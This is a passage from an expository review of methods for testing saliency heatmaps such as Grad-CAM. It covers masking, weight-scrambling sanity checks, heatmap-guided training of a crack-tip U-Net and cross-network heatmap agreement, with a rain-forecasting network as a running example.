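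*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) studies a network that predicts rain an hour ahead, which is closer to the Dutch task. It alters the network's internal features instead of the input, pushing them towards or away from a learned pattern such as rain carried by easterly winds. In one example, this made the area of heavier rain in the forecast grow or shrink. The test shows that the pattern affects the forecast, but it doesn't show which part of the radar map the network took the pattern from.

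A masking test on the Dutch networks would cover each of the 324 input areas that correspond to bottleneck cells, one at a time. At the 39 milliseconds per run that Stavrou and Mehrkanoon report, this would take about 13 seconds per forecast. The map would have the same resolution as a bottleneck heatmap, but it would also include influence that travels through the skip connections, because a change to the input reaches every route through the network. Repeating the test with the covered areas replaced by zeros, a blurred map and rain from another day would take less than a minute and show which bright areas depend on the choice of replacement.

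## Tests that alter the model

One way to test a heatmap is to change the network and see whether the heatmap changes with it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and computed the heatmap again for the same picture. If the new heatmap looks like the old one, neither can be showing what the network learned.

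### Scrambling the weights

In the main version of the test, the scrambling starts at the output layer and moves back one layer at a time until the whole network is random. Grad-CAM's heatmap should change in two stages, because it is a weighted sum of feature maps from one layer. While only the layers after that one are random, the feature maps stay the same and only their weights change. Once the scrambling reaches that layer, the feature maps change too.

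Adebayo and colleagues tested several classifiers, including Inception v3, whose weights they randomized in 17 steps. Grad-CAM passed because its heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. The Mechanical Turk workers in the original evaluation saw Guided Grad-CAM images, so the images that helped them barely depended on what the network had learned.

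In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Grad-CAM passed again, because its heatmaps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. They were also more disconnected.

Other researchers have repeated the result on classifiers. *FedXCrop* (2026) used 40 photographs of apple leaves and measured the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after scrambling. For Grad-CAM, the correlation was 0.39 when only the classifier at the end was random, and between 0.15 and 0.18 once the middle and early layers were random too. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, it was still 0.81 after the last block of convolutions was random. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) also found that Grad-CAM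 heatmaps degraded strongly. Plain gradients hardly changed in that study, although they had passed the test in 2018, so passing on one network does not guarantee passing on another.

### What a pass can hide

Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out, and Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient. For example, Grad-CAM passes, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights parts of a picture that a classifier cannot use. Averaging the gradients causes this error both before and after scrambling, so comparing the two heatmaps does not reveal it.

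A network that outputs an image can pass even more easily. At the last decoder layer, the Grad-CAM heatmap matches the forecast except for a constant and a scale factor. Suppose that layer of the eight-pixel strip network has two feature maps. One shows where the rain will be (4 mm at pixel 3 and 2 mm at pixel 7), and the other shows where it is now (4 mm at pixel 2 and 2 mm at pixel 6). The trained network gives them weights of 1 and 0, and scrambling changes these to 0.2 and 0.9. The target is the sum of all eight pixels.

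| Heatmap | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Scrambled network | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The heatmaps from the trained network and the one with random weights have a correlation of −0.07, an excellent result for this test. But each heatmap only repeats its own network's output, so neither shows which input pixels produced the forecast. The forecast itself, used as a heatmap, would pass the test just as well. *ODAM* (2023), which explains networks that draw boxes around objects, reports a similar result. With random weights, the predictions were totally wrong and the heatmaps changed too.

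Elementwise weighting at the input, or gradient times input, has the opposite problem: it can seem to fail the test even when the gradients change. Adebayo and colleagues found that its heatmaps keep the structure of the input even when the gradients come from a badly trained network. The effect was strongest for handwritten digits on a background of zeros, and a radar map also consists largely of zeros. On the strip, suppose scrambling changes the gradients at the two showers from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.8. The heatmap values change from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1.6, but the correlation over all eight pixels is 0.97 because the six dry pixels are zero both times. Comparing only the rainy pixels would be fairer on real radar maps.

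The choice of similarity measure can also determine the result. In the 2018 study, Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed according to rank correlation, but their scores on the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness, stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. The choice matters especially for smooth heatmaps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports one type of map whose cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963 after scrambling, although the top 10% of locations overlapped hardly more than they would by chance (0.109 against 0.10). An 18 × 18 rain heatmap is very smooth after enlargement, so it would be better to compare the ranking of its 324 cells before enlarging it.

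A more demanding test would change the model so that the evidence moves to a known place. We could train one network to predict the rain 30 minutes after the last of twelve radar maps, and another to predict the rain 30 minutes before the first. To predict the rain over the same town, the first network has to use the rain upwind of it, and the second the rain downwind. A faithful heatmap should therefore switch from one side of the town to the other, at least in layers before the network has shifted its representation of the rain to the predicted position.

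### Segmentation networks and weather models

In *TorchEsegeta*, Chatterjee, Das and colleagues (2021) ran the closest repetition of this test on networks with dense outputs. They scrambled the weights of three U-Nets that outline blood vessels in three-dimensional brain scans, and showed example maps from four explanation methods after two stages of scrambling. All the maps faded, and the Guided Grad-CAM maps disappeared at the first stage. They interpret this as a sign that Guided Grad-CAM depends most strongly on the weights.

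This is the reverse of the 2018 result, in which Guided Grad-CAM barely changed. Grad-CAM's ReLU may be the reason. If random weights near the output make the weighted sum of feature maps negative everywhere, the ReLU turns the whole heatmap black, and it stays black when multiplied by any other map. A blank map would then depend more on the sign of some random numbers than on the quality of the method. Keeping the negative values would show whether this happened.

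Two studies have run the test on weather models, but neither used Grad-CAM. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, explained forecasts for three regions by Aurora, a large model of the global atmosphere. They scrambled all its weights five times, with different random numbers each time, which gave 15 runs per method across the three regions. Integrated gradients and two methods based on masking produced nearly constant maps in all 15 runs. Plain gradients did so in 10, and kept less than 0.1% of their original strength on average.

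Such a complete collapse may reflect the scrambled model more than the quality of the explanations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that masking parts of the picture no longer changed the output of a fully scrambled ResNet-50. The correct heatmap for such a network is blank, so any method that measures a real effect will pass the test, however poorly it locates evidence in the trained network. Koprolin and colleagues themselves describe passing as necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not proof of scientific validity.

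In their version of the test, Lucatelli and colleagues compared explanations from the trained and scrambled models with each other and also with the input. The second comparison would be a valuable control for rain forecasts, because a heatmap could change after scrambling and still mostly trace the showers on the radar map.

Scrambled networks are also a useful control in deletion tests. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that heatmaps from a fully scrambled ResNet-34 scored slightly better on deletion than random noise. The architecture alone can therefore account for a small part of a deletion score, so a rain heatmap should have to score better than one from a scrambled copy of the same network.

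### Seven heatmaps for one crack-tip network

Talies and colleagues altered their models in a more controlled way by training them to produce heatmaps in particular places. Their U-Net takes measurements of how far each point on a metal sheet has moved horizontally and vertically under load, and marks the pixels where a crack ends.

To choose a heatmap method, seven were first compared on a single trained network. Four used gradients (Grad-CAM, two close variants and an elementwise version) and three did not (Score-CAM, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM). The heatmaps differed so much in shape and position that at least some of them must have misrepresented what this network used.

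The deletion test added noise to the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly the output stopped matching the original. The noise was adjusted for each network so that adding it to random pixels would lower the Dice score at a roughly steady rate. The gradient-based methods did significantly better on deletion and insertion, and needed fewer pixels to restore a Dice score of 0.8. All seven methods were about equally stable from one measurement to the next as a crack grew.

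Score-CAM did particularly badly, although it had done best in the tests by Hammoud and colleagues. Talies and colleagues conclude that each model and task needs its own evaluation. For their training experiment they chose Grad-CAM++, which weights each feature map using only its positive gradients. They averaged its heatmaps over the encoder blocks and the bottleneck.

### Training a heatmap to move

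The experiment grew out of an earlier comparison of two networks. The heatmaps of an ordinary U-Net followed the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors. Those of a network that coped better with new data highlighted the area ahead of the crack tip, where fracture theory predicts high stress. Talies and colleagues wanted to know whether pushing a U-Net's heatmaps towards the stress field would improve it. They added a second term to the training loss:

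total loss = Dice loss + 2 · (1 − cosine similarity of heatmap and target)

The Dice loss is one minus the Dice score. The second term is zero when the heatmap has the same shape as the target, whatever its overall brightness.

They used four targets. Two came from the theoretical stress field, one cut off at a threshold to give a solid patch and the other left to fade gradually. The other two were deliberately misleading. One was a square in the bottom-right corner, and the other was a pair of fading patches in the top-right and bottom-right corners. For each target they trained ten U-Nets from different random starting weights, using the Dice loss alone for the first 30 passes through the data and the total loss for the next 370. They trained ten more U-Nets without guidance for 400 passes.

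| Heatmap target | Dice loss | Deletion score after 30 passes | Final deletion score | Reliability on the most different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, solid | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Stress field, fading | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Lower Dice losses and deletion scores are better. The Dice losses look high because the correct answer is only a 3 × 3 square of pixels, while the networks learned from 5 × 5 squares. Even a perfectly centred 5 × 5 prediction would have a loss of 0.47.

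Compared with no guidance, both physical targets significantly lowered the Dice loss, and the misleading targets did not raise it. Talies and colleagues suggest that the corners still hold some information about the crack tip, because a crack changes how the sheet moves over a wide area. Guiding the networks away from the crack path may also have helped them ignore measurement errors there.

Reliability is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected patch. Measuring it doesn't require correct answers, so the researchers could also test the networks on two unlabelled data sets from other experiments, but a network can score well while marking the wrong place. Every group scored at least 0.97 on the labelled data and on the new set that resembled it more closely. On the other new set, the solid stress target scored highest, at 0.94, and the fading version of the same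 stress field scored lowest, at 0.67. As a group, the physically guided networks were not significantly more reliable on that set than the unguided ones (p = 0.38). The benefit on new data therefore depended on the form of the target, not just on whether it was physical.

Talies and colleagues also scored each network at its lowest validation loss, because the loss fluctuated a lot during training. They acknowledge that this shows the performance each approach can reach rather than what a user should expect, but argue that the comparison is fair because they treated every group alike. Equal treatment may not remove the bias completely. If two groups both averaged 0.75, but one fluctuated by 0.03 and the other by 0.08, their best versions would score 0.72 and 0.67. Measuring the selected networks on a separate labelled set would avoid this problem.

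### Two ways to read the result

In this experiment, networks with highlights in a corner found crack tips about as well as unguided ones. On one reading, the location of a heatmap's highlights is therefore weak evidence of how good a network is, whether that location seems sensible or strange. However, training could not fully control where the highlights fell, since the misleading heatmaps matched their targets less closely than the physical ones did.

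Because Grad-CAM averages gradients, training could even move the heatmap without changing the evidence the network uses. Suppose a feature map has four positions, with the value 8 in one corner and 0 elsewhere, and the gradients are 0 in that corner and 1 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.75, so Grad-CAM gives the corner a value of 6, although small changes there have no effect on the output. The extra loss term depends only on the heatmap, so training could reduce it by exploiting this mismatch. Grad-CAM++ has the same weakness, since it also gives each feature map a single weight.

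The other reading is that the heatmaps must have some connection to what the network uses, because the deletion scores worsened under misleading guidance and improved under physical guidance. If the misled networks had switched to using the corners, noise there should have quickly damaged their output and kept their deletion scores low. The test apparently detected that the new heatmaps were less faithful.

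However, the worsening is weak evidence. The misled networks ended at 0.59 and 0.55, no worse than the unguided ones at 0.60. Talies and colleagues argue that longer training did not cause the change, because the unguided score stayed the same. But they report exactly the same mean, standard deviation and confidence interval at both stages, which would be surprising for two separate measurements. All 50 networks trained identically for the first 30 passes, and the four guided groups averaged about 0.49 at that point. If the unguided networks were also near 0.49 then, and 0.60 is only their final score, ordinary training made the heatmaps worse by as much as misleading guidance did.

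The improvement under physical guidance is much clearer, since 0.36 and 0.31 are well below 0.60 (p = 0.0003 for the two groups together). The guided networks may have come to rely on the stressed area, or noise there may always have done the most damage, because the area surrounds the crack tip that the network has to mark. Ranking the *unguided* networks' pixels by the stress field itself would help to distinguish these explanations. If that ranking also scored about 0.35, much of the improvement would come from moving the heatmap to a better place, not from changing the network.

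Guidance also makes the heatmap less useful as a check on the network. If we trained a rain network to produce heatmaps that lie upwind of each town, it might forecast better. But an upwind heatmap would no longer be evidence that the network had learned how rain moves, because we would have trained the network to produce it. Only a test on the input could then show whether the network used the upwind rain.

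### Similar predictions with different heatmaps

Re Depaolini and Hasson examined whether heatmaps agree when nobody has tried to alter them, using their networks for predicting authenticity ratings of AI-generated images. They took six pretrained networks, left the convolutional layers unchanged, and trained a small new final section for each network ten times, with different starting weights and different divisions of the data. These networks output a single number, so Grad-CAM can be applied without choosing output pixels.

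| Network | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement between its ten heatmaps | Overlap of their brightest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The agreement column gives the average correlation between heatmaps for the same image. This correlation was high within each network, but much of the agreement arose because all ten versions had the same feature maps and could differ only in the weights of the Grad-CAM sum. Training the convolutional layers from scratch for each version would be a harder test, and the heatmaps might agree much less. Even with fixed feature maps, the brightest areas of DenseNet161's heatmaps overlapped by only 41% between versions, although the correlation between the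 versions' predictions was 0.90.

Grad-CAM heatmaps from different networks showed weak to moderate agreement. When Re Depaolini and Hasson masked small patches and measured the change in the prediction, the average correlation between networks was near zero, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35. The disagreement is therefore not unique to Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM's smoother heatmaps may make the networks appear to agree more than they do.

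Some of the networks relied on different information. Images that people found authentic also tended to have high technical quality, and the VGG networks predicted almost nothing about authenticity beyond what quality already explained. Their heatmaps were also unlike those of the other networks. The networks varied in accuracy too, with typical errors from 7.1 to 9.9 points on a 100-point scale. The fairest comparison is between Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, which were about equally accurate. Their heatmaps were much less alike than those from repeated training runs of Barlow Twins.

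Two networks can reach similar answers from different parts of an image, so their heatmaps can differ without either being wrong. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude only that a network's accuracy does not justify treating its heatmap as an account of what people respond to.

Their method would also help explain why the heatmaps from the deepest layers of the four Dutch rain networks disagree. Training each network ten times on the same data and comparing the heatmaps for the same storms would show whether heatmaps differ more between architectures than between copies of the same architecture.
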